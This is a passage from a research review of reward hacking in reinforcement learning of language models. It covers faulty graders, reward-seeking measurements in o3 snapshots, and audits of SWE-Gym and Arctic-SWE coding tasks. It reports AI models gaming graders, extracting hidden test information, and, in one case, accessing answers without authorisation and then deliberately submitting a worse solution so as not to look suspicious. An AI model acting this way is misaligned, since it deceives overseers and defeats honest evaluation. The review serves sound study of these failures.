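This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. The CoinRun agent seemed to seek the coin until researchers moved it away from the end of the level. Højmark and colleagues made a similar change to a model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of the model on invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader favors one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then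 had both copies write code and checked whose preference each one followed.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked as well, because a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the tester wants. An earlier version of the experiment was ambiguous because its documents described only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

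Let $p$ be how often the model's code has some feature when the model has learned that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. Let $q$ be how often it has that feature when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two in log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model favors the grader's preferences. Using log-odds keeps the measure useful for features that are already very common or very rare, where the rate has little room to change. The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

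The researchers then tested snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

In another test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The log-odds column applies the formula above to these rates.

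| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late snapshot was honest mainly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap between the rates is more informative than the rates themselves, because the documents mention honesty often and probably made the model more honest overall. The snapshots had no safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

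Exploitable environments may strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version deliberately trained to reward-hack. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the reward-hacking version. Because the training was deliberate, the comparison doesn't show how much reward-seeking would result from a few faulty tasks among thousands of sound ones.

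The rise during training may not happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a small project for a training course, but vigji published the code and all the outputs. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so both results could be correct.

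Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking from developers' and testers' reports on newer models. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the highest rate it had detected in any public model under one of its standard harnesses. In one case, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

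Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing its grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Claude Fable 5's internal representations of easily exploited environments differed from those of environments that were hard to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its training reward fell, which suggests that some of the reward had depended on attention to the grader. Unlike the triangle problem, which came from a wrong label, these findings haven't been traced to a particular faulty environment.

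Researchers are starting to work out which training conditions make such traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. OpenAI had to reconstruct the history of the goblins months after they appeared, and these measurements might help a lab notice such a trend during training.

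*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when reward-seeking should emerge, and suggests that more diverse training makes it more likely. A trick that exploits one environment is useless in most others, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. For each tenfold drop in its initial probability, the diversity needed grows by a roughly constant factor.

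If real training works this way, the variety that labs pay suppliers for has a drawback. Better graders would remove the exploits but wouldn't necessarily discourage reward-seeking. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also gets a high reward, so training can't penalise it.

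## How a wrong reward becomes learned behaviour

OpenAI traced the goblins from an odd behaviour back to a reward. Researchers can also start with the reward by introducing a known error into a grader they trust, training a model with the faulty grader, and using the original to measure what the model has learned. Early experiments of this kind suggested that training can still work despite a surprising number of wrong rewards. Later ones found that even an error that is rare at first can ruin a model if the model can learn to trigger it.

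### What random errors do to the signal

Let $r^*$ be the reward the designer intended, which is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the grader actually gives. Two rates describe the grader's errors:

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The false positive rate, $\rho^+$, is the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts. The false negative rate, $\rho^-$, is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Suppose the errors are random, so that every wrong attempt has the same chance of slipping through and every correct attempt has the same chance of rejection. A correct attempt then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. One formula covers both cases:

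$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average. If a share $p$ of the attempts is correct, the average reward is $\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] - (\rho^+ + Jp) = J\,(r^* - p)$$

With a sound grader, the result would be $r^* - p$. As long as $J$ is positive, random errors therefore only multiply the strength of learning by $J$ and don't change its average direction.

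If a grader accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 30% of correct ones, $J$ is 0.6. In a group where two of eight attempts are correct, an accurate grader would score the correct attempts 0.75 above the group's average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. With the faulty grader, correct attempts earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1, and the group's average is still 0.25. Correct attempts are now 0.45 above the average and wrong ones 0.15 below, which is 60% of the distances under the accurate grader. On average, 30% of the reward goes to wrong attempts.

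When $J = 0$, the grader accepts wrong attempts as often as correct ones, so the model drifts without improving. When $J$ is below zero, the grader accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the factor slightly. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that it becomes

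$$J \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the intended rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the rewards the grader gives. In the example the two are equal, because a quarter of the attempts earn reward either way, and the factor stays at 0.6. Once the model gets 90% of its attempts right, $\sigma$ is 0.3 and $\tilde\sigma$ is 0.48, so the factor drops to 0.375. It is also low, about 0.39, when only 5% of attempts are correct. Random errors hurt most where nearly all attempts deserve the same reward, because there they create most of the differences that GRPO learns from.

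Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. In their analysis, as long as $J$ is above zero, training eventually eliminates the wrong answers, and noise only slows it down. Training with a grader whose $J$ is 0.5 would take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. When they trained a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family on Python tasks, it improved with $J$ above zero and got worse with $J$ below zero, as predicted.

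But training runs are finite, and wrong rewards can leave a model much less accurate when training ends. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random while training several small models on mathematics. With a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40%, one of Meta's open Llama models lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while a Qwen model of similar size lost 27.4. $J$ was 0.3 in both cases, so other factors must also affect the loss. The team also proved that, under its assumptions, a noisy grader leads to a worse final model however long training lasts.

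*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies on grader errors, finds that these results don't really conflict. Rad and colleagues' prediction of a full recovery holds when nothing restrains the model. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the model settles closer to where it began. El Mansouri and colleagues also left out clipping, a standard cap on how far one update can change the probability of any piece of text. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

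### Forty per cent of rewards flipped

The optimistic view rests largely on an experiment from May 2025. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them. With 40% reversed, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

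Lv and colleagues warned that this tolerance held mainly for models that already reason well. Llama-3.1-8B did worse even with correct rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. At that rate $J$ is 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

How the errors are spread also matters. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all attempts at a question together, and expected that reversing them for individual attempts would only slow learning. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tried both on short Python exercises and found that reversing rewards for individual attempts did more damage. The table shows each model's best score, as the average share of tests passed.

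| Errors during training | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| 10% of groups reversed | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 10% of single attempts reversed | 0.864 | 0.866 |

Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average signal is 0.9 − 0.1, or 80% of the original. If every attempt in a group succeeded, the rewards are still equal after the reversal, so the group still provides no training signal. Reversing only one reward in such a group gives a correct attempt a large negative advantage, which trains the model against it.

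The single-attempt results rest on only one or two training runs per model. The evidence that training tolerates whole-group errors is stronger but still imprecise. With 20% of groups reversed, Qwen3 8B's scores late in training averaged within a point of the error-free runs, but the confidence interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Few real graders make random errors. A wrong program that passes a weak test once will pass it every time. Plesner and colleagues also replaced their tests with language models that guessed whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with the larger model but only 0.704 with the smaller one, far below every score in the table.

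In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues call an error in the reward random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a keyword. A model may learn to cause or avoid a systematic error, but it can't learn to cause a random one. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behaviour.

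To test this, Egashira and colleagues needed an otherwise perfect grader, so they used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can generate endless new ones and check every answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four attempts per question. Then they gave the trained models 500 more questions and graded the answers correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts.

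| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Sound | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
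| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe three ways training goes wrong. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up about as good. In a plateau, it improves but stops improving too early. In a collapse, it loses ability it had. Random errors mostly caused delays, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training when half its correct answers were rejected during training.

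Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. The pandas task created a similar pressure to satisfy an irrelevant condition, because its hidden test accepted only the developers' own sentence.

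The grader treated the two keywords the same way, but they had very different effects. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum properly. Soon almost every attempt earned reward, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to a normal answer. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.0534, when the correct result is 79.637. Training reinforced this whole way of answering, and the model lost the arithmetic ability it had.

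Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the trigger appears at the start and how well the behaviour that comes with it serves the real task. They measure the second with the conditional advantage. If $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain trigger $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that a sound grader would give attempt $i$, then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

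The researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase, the trigger. The table shows four of the runs. A positive value means that attempts containing the trigger are better than average. A sound grader leads to a final score of about 0.9.

| Phrase | Share of attempts at the start | Conditional advantage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
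| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Wrongly rewarding a phrase that tends to appear in good work causes a plateau, whether the phrase is common or fairly rare. If the phrase tends to appear in bad work, rewarding it is harmless when it is rare, because the model drops it while learning from correct rewards, but can destroy the model when it is common. When the rewarded phrase was "reason step by", which comes from the instructions, OLMo learned to repeat the instructions over and over without answering the question.

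The effect also depends on how consistently the wrong reward is given. When "python" was wrongly rewarded only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error at all.

The formula for $J$ fails here because it assumes fixed error rates. A model that rarely writes "python" gives the grader few chances to make a mistake, so a check before training finds a low false positive rate, but the rate rises as the model learns the trick. In one comparison, the grader with fewer errors at the start did more harm. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept them on one side only. The models trained with the one-sided grader ended up worse, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low.

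The effect of a fault also depends on the model. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" in these sums, so the faulty grader trained it as well as a sound one. But it collapsed under most versions of the grader that accepted near misses, while the other models only plateaued under that grader.

Using a sound grader for one training step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two. The researchers repeated the main runs three times and also tried a model with 32 billion parameters, and saw the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses. All of these results come from deliberately planted faults and a single kind of arithmetic problem.

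Similar collapses have happened with graders that nobody deliberately damaged. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, cited by Gupta and Joshi, describes a language-model grader that tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. The model being trained ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its outputs. In another experiment with a language-model grader, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

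### Why the studies seemed to disagree

By 2026 some papers described an imperfect grader as good enough, while others described bad data as destructive. Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of these results are compatible, because an error's effect depends on whether the model can find it and repeat it. Random errors mostly slow learning, and false positives that the model can exploit cause plateaus or collapse. A large group of errors falls between these two. They recur on particular tasks but offer no trick that works across many tasks, and the amount of harm they do varies.

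Leaky unit tests, which let wrong programs through, were nearly harmless in the most careful experiment of this kind. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) chose the main analyses in advance and trained two versions of a small Qwen coding model on 250 short Python exercises. One version earned reward by passing the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, and the other by passing a separate set of about a hundred per exercise. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison five times.

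The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new exercises, scored with the larger test set, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and the likely loss from leaky tests was at most 0.75 points. The share of rewards going to false positives didn't grow, even when Zhang trained for twice as long.

Part of the reason may be that many of the programs counted as wrong weren't wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives and confirmed real bugs in 47.57%. The rest included programs that failed only because of quirks in the larger test set. The bugs also varied. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. A model can't learn a general habit from unrelated bugs as it can from the word "python".

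This is somewhat reassuring about the lenient tests common in repository tasks. But Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, and an agent with a shell has many more ways to influence a test.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a Qwen mathematics model on 12,769 problems whose answer keys were all wrong. Each key held an incorrect answer that the same model had produced earlier. The trained model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems, than a model trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When only 10% of the keys were wrong, the loss was 1.5 points.

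These errors are harmful because the model easily produces the wrong answers they reward. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct answer keys, because it earned reward for mistakes it already tended to make. In Claude's triangle problem, the wrong key also matched an answer the model already seemed inclined to give.

Gupta and Joshi class these labels as errors that a model can't exploit. This is slightly imprecise, because the model does learn the wrong answer to each mislabelled question. But it can't learn a single behaviour that earns reward on every question, so the damage grows steadily with the number of wrong labels rather than escalating.

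Zhu and Kang also found a flaw in earlier evidence for robustness to wrong rewards. A previous study had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers, but many of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Of the 20 that Zhu and Kang checked, eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. A full check removed 16.4% of the data.

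Human errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from a popular collection in which a model turns a question into a database query, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original versions had 5–12% lower accuracy than when trained on the corrected ones.

A model can also learn reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins, through distillation, in which it imitates another model's attempts. In *Countdown-Code*, as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Khalifa and colleagues distilled six models on attempts of which only 1.2% contained reward hacking. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning in an environment where the models could overwrite the tests. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

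Without distillation, two of eight models learned to hack, and their real performance only levelled off. The rate with distillation was similar, at two in six, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether distillation makes hacking more likely. The two distilled models that hacked had a worse outcome, which fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger is more dangerous when it is common at the start, but with so few models the difference could be chance. Keeping only the attempts that had really solved their tasks removed the inherited hacking. This is easier than OpenAI's attempt to filter goblins out of its data, because a sound grader can identify failed attempts automatically.

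This synthesis implies that ten false positives that reward the same habit should worry a team building environments more than a hundred unrelated ones. Some of the unrelated ones are also easy to find. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model, and the exercises whose tests accepted wrong programs were largely the ones that later produced undeserved rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those rewards.

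### Learning from random rewards

In May 2025, the paper *Spurious Rewards* reported that random rewards had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards ignore the answer, so they have a $J$ of zero and should have taught the model nothing. A newsletter post from the time of the paper's release, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, grouped the result with several papers that questioned what this kind of training adds to a model.

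In a related experiment, Lv and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B a small reward for each of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. The model reached 70.21% on MATH-500 before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. They concluded that the model had learned to reason before reinforcement learning began, and that the rewards only brought out that ability.

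With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on a 2025 competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much one update can raise a phrase's probability. If the cap is 20%, a phrase with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a phrase at 0.85 can never reach its cap of 1.02 because probabilities stop at 1. Random rewards would therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For this model, that included working through problems in code, which happened to help. A later paper, *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

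*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest in 54.60% of cases, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. If random rewards had raised its MATH-500 score because it was good at mathematics, they should also have helped on new problems, but on a newly made set only correct rewards gave stable gains.

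*Mirage or Method?* (2025) favours the explanation that random rewards help when a model is already strong at the task. A Qwen model and a Llama model both improved with random rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle that they already handled well, but not on harder ones. Memorised mathematics problems can't easily explain those gains. Zhu and Kang found that the Qwen mathematics model fell below its starting level with random numbers as answer keys. This seems to conflict with the gains from random rewards, but a random key rejects nearly every correct answer, while a random reward accepts some of them.

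Gupta and Joshi leave the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Memorisation seems the best explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500, though not for the logic puzzles. Whatever the cause, we can't learn much about the harm from wrong rewards by using a test on which random rewards do nearly as well as correct ones. The 40% result is weaker evidence for this reason, since it also came from a Qwen model on MATH-500. The losses Zhu and Kang reported are more trustworthy, because they also appeared on competition problems, some of them newer than the model.

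Much of the field has the same weakness. In the synthesis, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results came from a single training run. Gupta and Joshi found audits of graders for long tasks that involve tools, but no study of what happens when an agent trains on those graders' errors.

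## The same agent trained on faulty and on repaired tasks, 2026

Most experiments on wrong rewards used arithmetic, short programs and deliberately planted errors. Between August and November 2026, three teams measured how naturally occurring defects affect agents that work for many turns in a terminal or a code repository. The SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues, the source of the Moto and pandas cases, is the most carefully controlled. It comes close to the experiment needed to test the bottleneck claim, in which the same model trains on faulty and on repaired tasks matched in number and difficulty.

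### Proving that a test rejects a correct fix

A reviewer who calls a test unfair may be wrong, and OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench probably removed many sound tasks for that reason. Zhang and colleagues therefore required evidence from running the tests. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared every check in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue and flagged any that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged check, each model wrote a "witness", a patch that does what the issue asks but differs from the gold patch in the disputed detail, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a witness that its writer considered a reasonable reading of the issue. Where the two models disagreed, each reviewed the other's witness.

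Of the 2,001 tasks the models judged, 55% had a test that rejected at least one correct fix. About half of these tests required behaviour that the issue doesn't specify.

Running the tests proves that they reject the witness, but deciding whether the witness is correct takes judgment. In a task from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the issue described a function that mishandled arrays with no dimensions, and the test also passed the function a plain integer. One model's output described the integer as beyond the scope of the issue, while the other's pointed to the issue's use of an integer to illustrate the cause of the bug. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of checks without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 flagged checks depended on information the agent couldn't have had, and each said the same of at most 3 of 30 unflagged checks.

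The team tried to repair many of the faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded, because a repair had to state what the tests require without revealing the solution, and the repaired task had to pass the whole audit again. The resulting collection, SWE-Gym-Verified, has 1,087 tasks.

### Training on original and audited tasks

Before training, the team had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each task eight times. The tasks it never solved were more likely to be broken than merely hard. In the set of original tasks chosen for training, 74% of those it never solved had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it solved one to seven times. The auditing models hadn't seen these pass rates. Human annotators' labels, made for another project, showed a similar contrast, 61% against 21%.

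Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets each had 77 tasks that the model had never solved and 435 that it had sometimes solved. Before this training, the model passed 48.3% of its attempts on the original set and 49.8% on the audited set. The two sets shared 314 tasks. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a rewritten issue, so comparing the two sets mostly tests the effect of replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. The third set replaced the never-solved tasks in the original set with other original tasks that the model sometimes solved. The fourth set added stricter tests to the audited tasks.

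The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on two benchmarks from other repositories, averaged over three training runs per set. The SWE-Bench Pro scores are for the version that Dan and colleagues repaired.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Original tasks, none of them never-solved | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
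| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Audited tasks with stricter tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

The agent scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified after training on the audited tasks than after training on the original ones, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, where training on the original tasks hadn't helped at all. On each benchmark alone, the results of the two groups of runs overlap. But averaged over both benchmarks, each of the three audited runs gained more than any of the three original runs. If the two sets of tasks were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six.

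On a separate set of 100 tasks, the original and audited runs scored similarly for the first 40 of 80 steps, then diverged. The original runs peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by the end, while the audited runs finished at 53.0%. The main table doesn't show this decline because it uses the best saved version of each run.

### Why a pass-rate filter keeps the faulty tasks that teach

Many training recipes drop tasks that the model never solves. Most of those tasks are broken, but dropping them doesn't replace an audit, because they have little effect on training anyway. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts whose rewards differ, and on a broken task that the model never solves, all the attempts in nearly every group fail. The table shows how the two kinds of faulty task in the original set contributed to training.

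| Faulty tasks | Number | Share of all tasks | Share of groups with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training | 85 | 16.6% | 19.5% |

Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that faulty tasks produce. A task that the model passes two times in eight appears suitably difficult, whether the other six attempts failed to fix the bug or fixed it but worded a warning differently.

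To find out how often this happened, Zhang and colleagues switched off the disputed checks and reran the tests on old failed attempts. They could do this cleanly for 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks. On those tasks, 30% of the failed attempts now passed, and 26 of 49 mixed groups contained at least one attempt that now passed.

A filter also discards sound tasks that are hard at first. In the audited runs, 6.9% of the mixed groups came from tasks that had survived the audit but that the model had initially never solved, because it began to solve some of them as it improved.

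The filtered set had the largest share of mixed groups and the highest training reward of the four sets, but its results were no better than the original set's. That last finding is uncertain because it depends on one of the three filtered runs, which ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set would have beaten the original set, with an average gain of 2.3 points. The audited set's lead over the filtered set is more reliable, since it stays at 1.6 points or more whichever run is left out.

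*Arctic-SWE* is consistent with the view that tasks an agent keeps failing do little harm. Its training system stopped using a task after every attempt in three consecutive groups had failed. This rule saved computing time, but accuracy was about the same with it (53.2%) as without it (53.9%).

### Whether stricter tests help

Zhang and colleagues also looked for wrong patches that passed the tests. They counted a passing patch as a false positive only if both models judged it wrong and a script confirmed the fault. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the gold patch but different output on the suspect patch. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were false positives. The rule catches only patches that break something that used to work, so the real share is probably higher.

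The team turned the scripts into 493 new tests, covering 143 of the 512 audited tasks, and trained the model with them. Scores on the two benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Training reward on the 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, but it fell by about as much when the team applied the new tests to patches from the earlier audited runs, which had never trained on them. The drop is therefore not evidence that the model learned something different. In the two runs that the team compared, the pass rate on the new tests was only 0.4 and 1.8 points higher for the model trained on them than for the old one.

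One reason is that the new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives. The team discarded any test that rejected a possibly correct patch, which ruled out most tests in some tasks. In one task from Pydantic, a library for checking data, five of the seven distinct passing patches were wrong. The team kept only one of five candidate tests, and it caught one of the five wrong patches. Another reason is that the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so a model that had started to write fewer wrong patches might not have scored higher.

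*Arctic-SWE*, published a month earlier, reports a clear benefit from stricter tests. In its audit, a model wrote both wrong patches that a competent programmer might submit and correct patches that differed from the gold patch, then scored them with the grader used in training. One task was to rename a class in Amaranth, a hardware-design library, from EnumMeta to EnumType, as Python had done. A one-line patch that only added the new name as an alias passed all 20 tests. Another task involved inverting black-and-white images in Pillow, an image library. Its only test called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

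Only 7,500 of the 21,099 tasks from three collections passed both the standard fail-to-pass check and this audit, including 1,233 whose issue was rewritten. The tests accepted a plausible wrong patch in 5,351 tasks and were too strict in 3,143.

*Arctic-SWE* used a model to rewrite the tests of the lenient tasks. One old test, `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, appears to require a list with one entry, but Python treats the second value as an error message, so any non-empty list passes. The new version compares the list with the exact expected contents. *Arctic-SWE* then trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,889 of these tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. The copy trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

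The difference in how much was corrected probably explains much of the disagreement. The *Arctic-SWE* team chose tasks whose tests were known to accept a wrong patch and replaced the tests for all of them. In SWE-Gym, the new tests covered 28% of the tasks and rejected about 19% of the passing patches for those tasks, or very roughly 5% of all rewarded patches. The faults also differ in kind. Many of the patches rejected in SWE-Gym may have been real fixes with a side effect, whereas the alias in Amaranth leaves the requested work undone. A model could learn a general habit from the second kind of fault, though the *Arctic-SWE* team doesn't know which shortcuts its model used.

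Chance may also have contributed to the 3.6-point gap. *Arctic-SWE* compares only one run on each version of the tasks, and its developers put the spread between repeated runs of the same recipe at about 2 points. The gap is larger than that, but nobody has repeated the experiment. Zhang's more precise comparison on short Python exercises found almost no harm from lenient tests, but many of the undeserved rewards there did not reinforce a common shortcut. On this evidence, stricter tests are most likely to help where many tasks reward shortcuts and the new tests block most of them.

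### 62% without repairing a single task

*Arctic-SWE* also contains strong evidence that faulty tasks need not hold a model back much. Before auditing any tasks, the team trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 3,606 tasks from R2E-Gym with their original issues and tests. The table compares this model with the one later trained on the 7,500 audited tasks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, original | SWE-Bench Pro, repaired |
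|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 25.0 | 37.9 |
| 3,606 unrepaired | 62.0 | 38.3 | 60.5 |
| 7,500 audited | 65.0 | 38.3 | 59.7 |

Training on the unrepaired tasks added 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the larger, audited set added another 3 points. That 3-point gain shrinks to 2.2 when both models generate answers with the same settings during testing. The audited set added nothing overall on either version of SWE-Bench Pro, although it added 3.3 points on the Python tasks in the repaired version.

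The team credits the result to its training recipe. In its system, some processors generate attempts while others update the model, so an attempt may come from an outdated version of the model. At first, one server had 186 requests waiting while others had 8. Attempts on the overloaded server took so long that the system discarded 27 per update as too old. Spreading the work evenly cut this to 0.8 and nearly halved the time per update. The team also made the two sets of processors calculate more similarly, so that the probabilities they computed for the model writing a given text differed less.

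Individual training settings mattered about as much as the quality of the tasks. Weighting each attempt equally in an update, regardless of its length, lowered the average score by 3.4 points compared with weighting each token equally. Penalizing long attempts lowered the average by 6.5 points.

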